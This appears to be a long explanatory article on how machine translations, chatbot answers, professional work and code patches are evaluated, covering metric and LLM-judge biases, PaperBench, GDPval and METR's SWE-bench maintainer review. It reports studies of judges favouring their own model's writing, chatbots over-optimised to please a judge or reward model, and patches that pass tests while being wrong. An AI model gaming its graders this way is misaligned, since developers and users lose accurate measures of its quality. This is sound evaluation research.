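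Kocmi and colleagues had warned of this bias before the 2025 human ratings were available, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall in Icelandic confirmed their warning. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

General-purpose LLM judges were mostly unaffected in 2025, perhaps because few developers were optimising for them yet, but that has begun to change. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a University of Amsterdam system that asks a language model to translate a text and then to produce a better translation. A language model acting as judge compares the candidates in pairs and chooses the more accurate. Scores from a similar judge would therefore be doubtful for that system, even if LLM judges had no preference for their own writing.

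### Whether metrics now agree with experts as well as experts do

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), Proietti, Perrella and Navigli compared human raters with automated metrics by measuring both against another set of human ratings. The best metrics often did as well as the human raters or better, but the researchers warned against taking this as proof of parity.

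The result may well be real. A metric trained on many people's ratings may reproduce their shared standard more consistently than any one rater, who has personal habits and gets tired. If the metric and a second expert are both compared with the same first expert, noise in the first expert's ratings lowers both scores. If the metric still scores higher, it predicts the first expert's ratings on those texts better than the second expert does.

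But this is a low standard, because a metric can beat the second expert and still fall well short of the agreement ceiling. Noisy ratings also make it hard to find a significant difference between a good rater and a mediocre one. The 2018 claim about Chinese–English translation had the same weakness, because a careless panel makes parity easier to reach under its definition. When raters miss an error, as some did in the Serbian texts at WMT25, a metric that also misses it gets credit for agreeing with them.

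WMT25 had two independent human ratings for most language pairs, which makes it possible to see where each explanation fits. Lavie and colleagues used them to test how well evaluators could find catastrophic translations, defined as those the first rater scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms.

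| Target language | Second human rater | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | Sentinel-src, which never sees the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% | 18% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 74% | 8% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 23% | 14% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 54% | 26% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 15% | 13% |

In Russian, the second rater did no better than Sentinel-src. The two raters hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic, so the LLM judges' slightly higher scores are almost no evidence of their ability. In Icelandic, the second rater did much better than Sentinel-src, and GPT-4.1 did better still, which is the table's best evidence of real parity.

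The people agreed far more in Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, where many systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script, and both LLM judges did clearly worse than the people there. Claude scored 77% in Arabic, but Sentinel-src scored 76% without seeing any translations, presumably because so many were catastrophic that flagging all of them was a good strategy. The automatic filter that WMT used to choose systems for human evaluation had also let these failures through.

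A better test of parity would compare both a metric and a single expert with the average rating of several other experts, which is less noisy than one expert's rating. It would also need to report rare, serious errors separately. For a publisher who uses a metric to decide which translations can skip human review, matching an expert on ordinary passages matters little if the metric lets through a page in the wrong dialect.

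## Language models as judges of chat answers

At WMT25, the best general-purpose language models, given only a prompt, ranked translation systems better than metrics trained on years of human ratings. Chat assistants need this kind of evaluator even more, because a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has many good answers, and two of them may share few words.

### How verdicts become a ranking

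*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to use an LLM judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question and two answers, and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. The prompt can also include a correct solution, which helps with mathematics. The judge usually writes a short explanation with its verdict.

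Developers then average the verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. A chatbot that beats its rival on 380 of 800 questions and ties on 120 has a win rate of (380 + 60) / 800 = 55%. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 systems to 1,225 for 50, so some benchmarks save computation by comparing each system with one fixed baseline. Single-answer grading takes even less computation, but it may miss small differences, and its scores can shift with a different judge model.

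### The 2023 comparison with people

Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges against two sets of human votes. For the first, they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The second set came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The researchers sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes from its first month.

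The LLM judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, it counted as a tie. The table shows how often two judges gave the same verdict on the first question of each MT-Bench conversation. Judges who guessed at random would agree 33% of the time with ties included and 50% of the time without them.

| | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
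| MT-Bench: two people | 63% | 81% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and a person | 64% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 and a person | 54% | 83% |
| Chatbot Arena: Claude v1 and a person | 53% | 84% |

The often-repeated claim that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out about a third of the MT-Bench comparisons. Leaving out ties also makes the weaker judges look almost as good as GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and the Arena voter both chose a winner in only 51% of comparisons, while GPT-4 and the voter did so in 63%, so the column excludes more of the comparisons that GPT-3.5 might have got wrong.

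GPT-4's 85% agreement was close to the best possible result on these questions. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, which limits how often even a perfect judge, one that always predicts the majority's choice, can agree with one person. If disagreement is spread evenly over the questions, each person sides with the majority about 89% of the time (0.894² + 0.106² = 0.81), so the perfect judge would also agree with one person 89% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest, that figure falls to 81%. The highest possible agreement is therefore between 81% and 89%.

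But many of the comparisons were easy because the chatbots differed so much in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of chatbots and about 70% of the time on the most closely matched. A developer choosing between two good chatbots should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The judgment may have included something they had missed, or its explanation may just have been persuasive.

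### The order of the answers

To measure the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30%. Claude v1 favoured the first answer for 75% of the pairs. This was a hard test, because a judge that finds no difference in quality has little besides order on which to base a choice.

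Better models have greatly reduced position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared trained annotators with 12 LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Both groups chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and neither clearly preferred one position. The small model Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31%, and chose the first position in both orders 46% of the time. GPT-5 slightly favored the second position.

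Running every comparison in both orders cancels position bias on average, but it doubles the number of judgments. Contradictory verdicts count as ties, so a judge with a strong position bias provides little information on close comparisons.

### Length, and how AlpacaEval corrected for it

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 paraphrase the list, and inserted the paraphrase above the original. The new answers were longer but contained no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers, and GPT-4 preferred two.

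Bias toward longer answers is harder to measure with ordinary answers, because a longer answer may be more useful. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared the judges with human annotators. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. When rating overall quality, the two groups chose the longer answer almost equally often if both answers were of similar length, but the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often if it was at least twice as long.

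Developers who know that a judge favors long answers can raise a chatbot's score by telling it to write more. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark's developers originally ignored length because people in their data had a similar preference for long answers, but nobody had written those answers to score well with the judge. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

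Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the chatbot) = logistic( model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. The "model" term is the chatbot's general strength relative to the baseline, and the "instruction" term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The number φ measures how much length affects the judge's verdicts on this chatbot. The tanh function levels off for large values, so once an answer is very long, extra length has little further effect. After fitting the regression, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. This average estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length.

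Suppose a chatbot is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 1, and its answer to an average instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) = 0.76, the judge prefers the chatbot with probability logistic(0.76) = 68%. Without the length term, the probability is 50%.

After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, depending on the instructions about detail. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open models trained on preference data, which is consistent with the suspicion that they had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

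The improvement in correlation is uncertain (p = 0.07), and a correlation over such a wide range of models is weak evidence of how well AlpacaEval ranks the best ones. The correction could also remove credit for real quality if a chatbot writes more when it has more to contribute. A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting short the answers to questions that the chatbot handles badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length and cancels them. Dubois and colleagues limited this by penalising large values of φ.

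### Style and wrong answers

LLM judges can also mistake a well-presented answer for a correct one. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did this even with elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, but it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt and then received that solution as a reference.

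Their experiments with training chatbots support the same conclusion. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations that users had shared online. Its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The model had learned to write the kind of answer GPT-4 rated highly without learning many new facts. People may have preferred those answers too, since a chatbot that follows instructions is more useful, so the higher MT-Bench score wasn't necessarily wrong, but it was poor evidence of knowledge.

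*JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. A GPT-4o judge prompted to write its own answer first chose correctly for 56.57% of the pairs, hardly better than chance. Today's leading models are far better at mathematics and reasoning, so this figure is out of date. It is still sensible to give the judge a correct answer when one exists, taken from a source other than the answers being compared.

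### Preference for a model's own writing

In the 2023 votes, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a rate about 25 points higher. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call this a bias. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better, which makes bias hard to establish.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to take quality out of the comparison. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two others, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders, and did the same with pairs in which neither answer was its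 own:

self-preference = share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − share of other pairs where it picks a given answer in both orders

Subtracting the second share adjusts for judges whose verdicts often change with the order of the answers, since they firmly pick any given answer less often. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and a given answer it hadn't written in 43.4%, so its self-preference was 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shares were 19.3% and 42.2%. Its self-preference was −0.229, so it tended to choose the other model's answer.

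Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed little bias either way. Seven of the 20 were poor judges even when one answer was clearly better, so their figures mean little. Yang and colleagues found a large self-preference in some capable models, but no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) overstated the study's findings when it reported that greater capability often came with more bias.

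The method also depends on two LLM judges to decide which answers are equally good, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their sorting agreed with the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult. If both judges undervalue one model's style, the answers they consider equal to that model's will actually be worse, and the model will look biased for choosing its own.

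Other studies found a more uniform bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own, including two Qwen models whose answers the panel ranked last. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on tasks that involve images. The studies used different models, tasks and measures of quality, so they don't directly contradict the mixed results from the 20 models. But nobody can safely assume the direction or size of the bias for a new judge on a new task.

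One likely cause, according to Tech Times, is that a model tends to give higher scores to text to which it assigns high probability, which includes its own writing. This would also favour related models. Mikhailov and colleagues examined 12 pairings of a judge with answers from the same model or family, and in nine of them the judge favoured those answers by 5 to 11 points. GPT-5 favoured answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 by 11 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down answers from that version of GPT-4 by 7.

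A judge from another company is therefore safer, but not always independent. Developers often train chatbots on text written by other companies' models, and seldom disclose which ones. A judge may then reward a chatbot for imitating it. Splitting the judge's decision into parts reduces self-preference somewhat. Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference in four biased models by an average of 31.5%.

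### Agreement depends on the task

A judge that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another, even with the same model and a similar prompt. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), people worked with chatbots on three tasks: generating an image as close as possible to a target picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results with a rubric for each task, and three people used the same rubrics to score 54 results per task.

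The published comparison is between two people's agreement with each other and GPT-5's agreement with the average of all three people's scores. This favours GPT-5, because an average is less noisy than one person's scores. If any two raters correlate at r, a similar fourth rater should correlate with the average of the first three at √3 × r / √(1 + 2r). The values in the third column of the table come from this formula, which is only approximate for rank correlations.

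| Task | Two people | One person and the average of three others (estimate) | GPT-5 and the average of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an image | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Job message | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

GPT-5 did slightly better than another person would have at judging the images, but about half as well on the two writing tasks. Across the tasks, its average correlation was 0.301, compared with 0.298 between two people, so Morabito and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But averaging obscures the difference between the tasks, and the two figures aren't measured on the same basis. The sample is small, with a standard error of about 0.14 on each correlation, so the true gap on the writing tasks could be much smaller or larger. Low agreement between people doesn't explain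 GPT-5's weaker results on the writing tasks, because the third column already accounts for it.

The main experiment in the same paper raises doubts about using human ratings as the standard. The researchers told some participants that they were using a better model than they were, and others that they were using a worse one. Participants rated the model described as better more highly, and the gap in ratings narrowed but did not close after they had used it. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. Chatbot Arena avoids much of this problem by hiding the chatbots' names until people have voted.

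In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that agreement with human ratings differed between the item level and the system level, as it does in translation. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. When averaged by model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores followed the broad trend of human ratings but differed a lot in size. Its scores were unreliable for single interpretations that went beyond the literal meaning. The researchers recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models, not to replace human raters. The study had 60 human-rated interpretations, or 12 per model, which was too few to support a finer ranking.

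Agreement also varies with the criterion and the language. In the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge, matching the annotators on 68.8% of verdicts. Always giving the most common verdict for each language and criterion would have matched 66.0%. The gap is small partly because annotators declared a tie in 94.6% of safety comparisons, and the judges tended not to. On safety in Yoruba, three of the judges almost always picked a winner and were right only 6% of the time. Gemini still distinguished the three possible verdicts much better than a fixed guess would, so its accuracy alone could make it look either better or worse than it was. Each pair had only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed.

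### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge that gives the same score every time can still be unreliable. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. Nine people scored the same answers from 0 to 100.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
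| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but further from the human scores. Noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlations, because two people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for ratings of text. The results show that repeatability is a poor guide to accuracy. They don't show how accurate a leading judge is today, because the judges tested were small and old, and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

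Averaging repeated runs removes errors that change from run to run, but not a constant bias. A panel of different models should help more, but only if their errors are unrelated. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the five best judges agreed more with one another (kappa 0.46) than with people (kappa 0.28). The panel's majority vote did slightly worse than Gemini alone. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In most of these cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

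A clear explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. The same researchers showed people the judges' explanations of their verdicts, without the question or the answers. When the judge had disagreed with the annotator, readers could still identify the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% pointed to the annotator's choice. The judges could justify their mistakes fluently, which makes it harder to interpret people's willingness in 2023 to change their votes after reading GPT-4's reasoning.

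### Training a chatbot to please the judge

Training can change the length of a chatbot's answers, how confidently they are presented and how closely they resemble the judge's own writing. Once the judge's score becomes a training target, the chatbot will learn whichever of these changes raises it. Developers can't exploit position bias this way, because the benchmark sets the order of the answers.

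Researchers first studied this with reward models, networks trained on people's choices between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to raise the predicted score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this training continues. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against one of these proxies, and scored the result with the gold model.

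The gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy score means a lower true one. For reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the curve has this form:

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

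| KL divergence | 0 | 1 | 7.4 | 25 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Change in true score | 0 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0 |

By the last column, training has cancelled the whole improvement, but a developer watching only the proxy score would see it still rising. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from that point, so it was no better than stopping training earlier. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A model stood in for the human raters in these experiments, so the results are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it would peak with real human ratings.

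Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices. The same formula fitted the results well, this time with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Adding a length correction to the training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. AlpacaEval's length correction made a leaderboard harder to inflate with long answers, but training a chatbot against a judge can still exploit the judge's other weaknesses.

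LLM judges are now used in this training to choose between answers when human preferences are too expensive to collect. Yang and colleagues recommend checking a judge for self-preference before using its verdicts this way. Otherwise, a chatbot trained by a judge from its own model family could be rewarded for sounding more like that family. A second LLM judge may not be a reliable check on the result, since judges share so many errors. Even without training, some people have raised their position on LLM-judged leaderboards with answers that had no merit.

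Rubrics may reduce self-preference, depending on their items. A 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues, cited by Mikhailov and colleagues, found that self-preference was stronger on subjective items, such as tone, than on items the judge could verify, such as whether the answer followed an instruction. A chatbot can satisfy "explains the risks clearly" by adopting a manner the judge favors, but it has to keep its answer short to satisfy "contains no more than 200 words", which a program can check without a judge.

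## Grading professional work: rubrics, software tests and expert reviewers

Most people can choose between two chat answers in a few minutes, but judging a financial model or a piece of software requires a specialist and often takes much longer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts took more than an hour on average to compare pieces of work from their own professions. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), grading a single attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper took tens of hours. An automated grader would save far more time on this work than on chat answers, but it is also harder to validate, because the expert ratings needed to check it are expensive.

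### Dividing a task into criteria

Experts can write a rubric once, and a language model can then apply it to every submission. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, physicians write the criteria and a model checks whether each response meets them. PaperBench, also from OpenAI, uses the same method for research. An AI agent gets one of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and has to write code that reproduces the paper's results, without seeing the original code or the rubric.

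Each rubric is a tree. The top level is a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The next level lists the separate contributions, and the levels below that break them into increasingly specific requirements. The lowest level consists of pass-or-fail criteria that an expert who knows the paper could check in less than 15 minutes. Some test whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its results match the paper's. Each requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a paper has two contributions with weights of 2 and 1, and an agent scores 60% on the first and 0% on the second, its overall score is (2 × 60% + 1 × 0%) / 3 = 40%.

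The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final criteria. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

The LLM judge grades one criterion at a time as met or not met. It receives the paper, the whole rubric and the ten submission files it ranked as most relevant. To test it, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their grades with the judge's. The table gives each judge's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms.

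| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini and called it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert. They don't give a comparable figure for agreement between two experts who grade the same submission independently, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge's errors. They also note that the judge's verdicts can vary between runs and that it still needs testing on submissions designed to fool it. All these judges are old models now, and a current one would probably do better.

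With hundreds of criteria per paper, random mistakes mostly cancel out, but the total can still be biased. Suppose a judge is right 83% of the time, both on criteria the submission meets and on those it doesn't. It would give a submission that meets 20% of the criteria a score of 0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 30%, and one that meets 40% a score of 43%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. With about 400 equally weighted criteria, the random error in each score is only about 2 points, so the scores would look precise despite the bias.

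The real judge is clearly better than this at recognising missing work. Four of the six agents in the main experiment scored 6% or less, while a judge that wrongly credited 17% of unmet criteria would have given them at least 17%. PaperBench's rules help, because a submission without a script to run its code automatically gets zero on every criterion about execution or results. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to the final score, and anyone using such a judge needs to know how often it credits missing work and how often it overlooks work that is there.

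Running the code also makes the grading stricter. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the judge only reads the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one. Some drop is expected, since reproducing a result is harder than writing plausible code. But the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.48, so the code-only version is a poor guide to which papers an agent has replicated.

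### GDPval's grader and the experts

GDPval covers work for which nobody can list every requirement in advance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from an AI model and a professional, and chose the better one or declared a tie. They considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness.

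OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make these comparisons for the 220 tasks it has published. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if it favours the model's work, 0 if it favours the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between an expert's verdict (H) and the grader's (A) is then:

agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

When the expert prefers the model's work, agreement is 0.5 if the grader rates the two as tied and 0 if it rates the professional's work higher.

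The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap understates the difference, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% by getting half credit whenever the expert picked a winner. The grader scored 15.7 points above that baseline, about three-quarters of the experts' 20.8.

If we ignore ties, the same reasoning we used for the MT-Bench votes implies that a perfect grader would agree with a single expert between 71% and 82% of the time. The GDPval grader's agreement rate is below this range.

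Its average also hides differences between models. The grader's agreement with experts was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, a result that Patwardhan and colleagues link to the tendency of models to favour their own answers. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable for comparing the strongest models from different companies, which is where a buyer most needs it.

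The automated grader also can't grade every task. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from these figures, for reasons such as needing internet access or software in a language other than Python. The grader processes sounds other than speech poorly, and missing fonts can change how documents are rendered for grading. The researchers do not consider it a full substitute for experts and recommend human comparison as the main method.

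The human comparisons are also flawed, because experts may have recognised some models from their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who dislikes AI-written work could then have marked it down.

A grader that is worse than an expert can still help improve the work. In one experiment, GPT-5 produced four versions of each piece of work and a GPT-5 judge picked the best. The researchers also gave the model producing the work internet access and told it to check its calculations and view its documents as images before submitting them. Human experts then preferred its work about five percentage points more often. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the judge. The experts were needed to confirm that the work had improved, because a higher score from the judge alone could not have confirmed it.

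### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to avoid the problem of expert judgment, because a program can run the code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for AI coding agents, uses 500 real bug fixes from 12 widely used Python projects, according to Epoch AI. The agent gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. An automated grader then runs tests on the agent's change, known as a patch. Confident writing or a model's familiar style can affect an LLM judge's scores, but not the test results.

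A test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to check. Suppose a function that averages a list of prices crashes when the list is empty, and the new test requires it to return 0 instead. A patch that returns 0 on any error will pass. It will also return 0 when one of the prices is corrupted, which is worse than crashing because nobody will notice the error.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide whether a project accepts a patch. METR, an evaluation organisation, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, which accounted for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests. They knew that the patches had passed but not whether a person or an AI had written them.

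The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' standards differ and projects change over the years, so an AI patch could be rejected for reasons that have little to do with its quality. To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted for 34% of tasks would therefore get 50%.

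Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24 points lower than the test pass rate on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment is rough. The 68% figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high.

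The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons:

- The patch didn't fix the problem, or contained a bug of its own.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code in the project.
- It worked but was badly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Someone who only wants the bug fixed today may not care about the third, but maintainers do because they will have to understand and change the code for years. The other two are errors that no one would want, and the tests missed them.

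Tests also gave a misleading picture of progress between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and its successor, Claude 4 Opus, on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose. The newer model had mostly replaced failing patches with ones that passed but were badly written. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on nearly the same number of tasks (61 and 63), yet maintainers found far more to criticise in the quality of GPT-5's code. METR also found that acceptance rates had improved more slowly than test results, but the evidence was weak and the finding depended on which models METR included.

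The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. Maintainers looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where this had happened. A failed test is therefore good evidence that a patch is unacceptable, and a team can safely use the tests to discard patches. A person still needs to review the rest, because passing the tests doesn't show that a patch is acceptable.

METR does not conclude that AI models cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The fixes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 changed lines. The average was more than 500 in an earlier comparison by METR's staff, which covered 18 tasks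 and one model.

The gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may help explain a puzzling result from early 2025, when METR found that AI tools slowed down open-source developers. The best models of the time could already pass the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but the developers needed patches they could merge, and fixing a patch that merely passes the tests takes time.

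### When hand grading separates models that benchmarks don't

Epoch AI's index of model capabilities combines results from many benchmarks, most of them graded automatically. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. So when the researchers had models do Epoch's own work, they graded the results by hand.

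The index and hand grading disagreed in both rounds. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index in October 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 slightly behind. Hand grading on 11 tasks put both at 65%. In November, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on the index, but Hong found Fable 17 points ahead in the hand grading.

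With so few tasks, one or two unusual results can change an average a lot. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 20 / √11, or about 6 points. A gap of 17 points is then unlikely to be due to chance, although its exact size is uncertain. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and another employer might rank the models differently.

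The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgment or inferring a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Most of the work that benchmarks can grade automatically is the kind that models already do well, so a benchmark index will tend to overrate models as employees.

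Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If models applied the rubrics to save the cost of hand grading, this self-preference would change how the models ranked and could also lead an employer to think that a model had reached the human standard when it had not.

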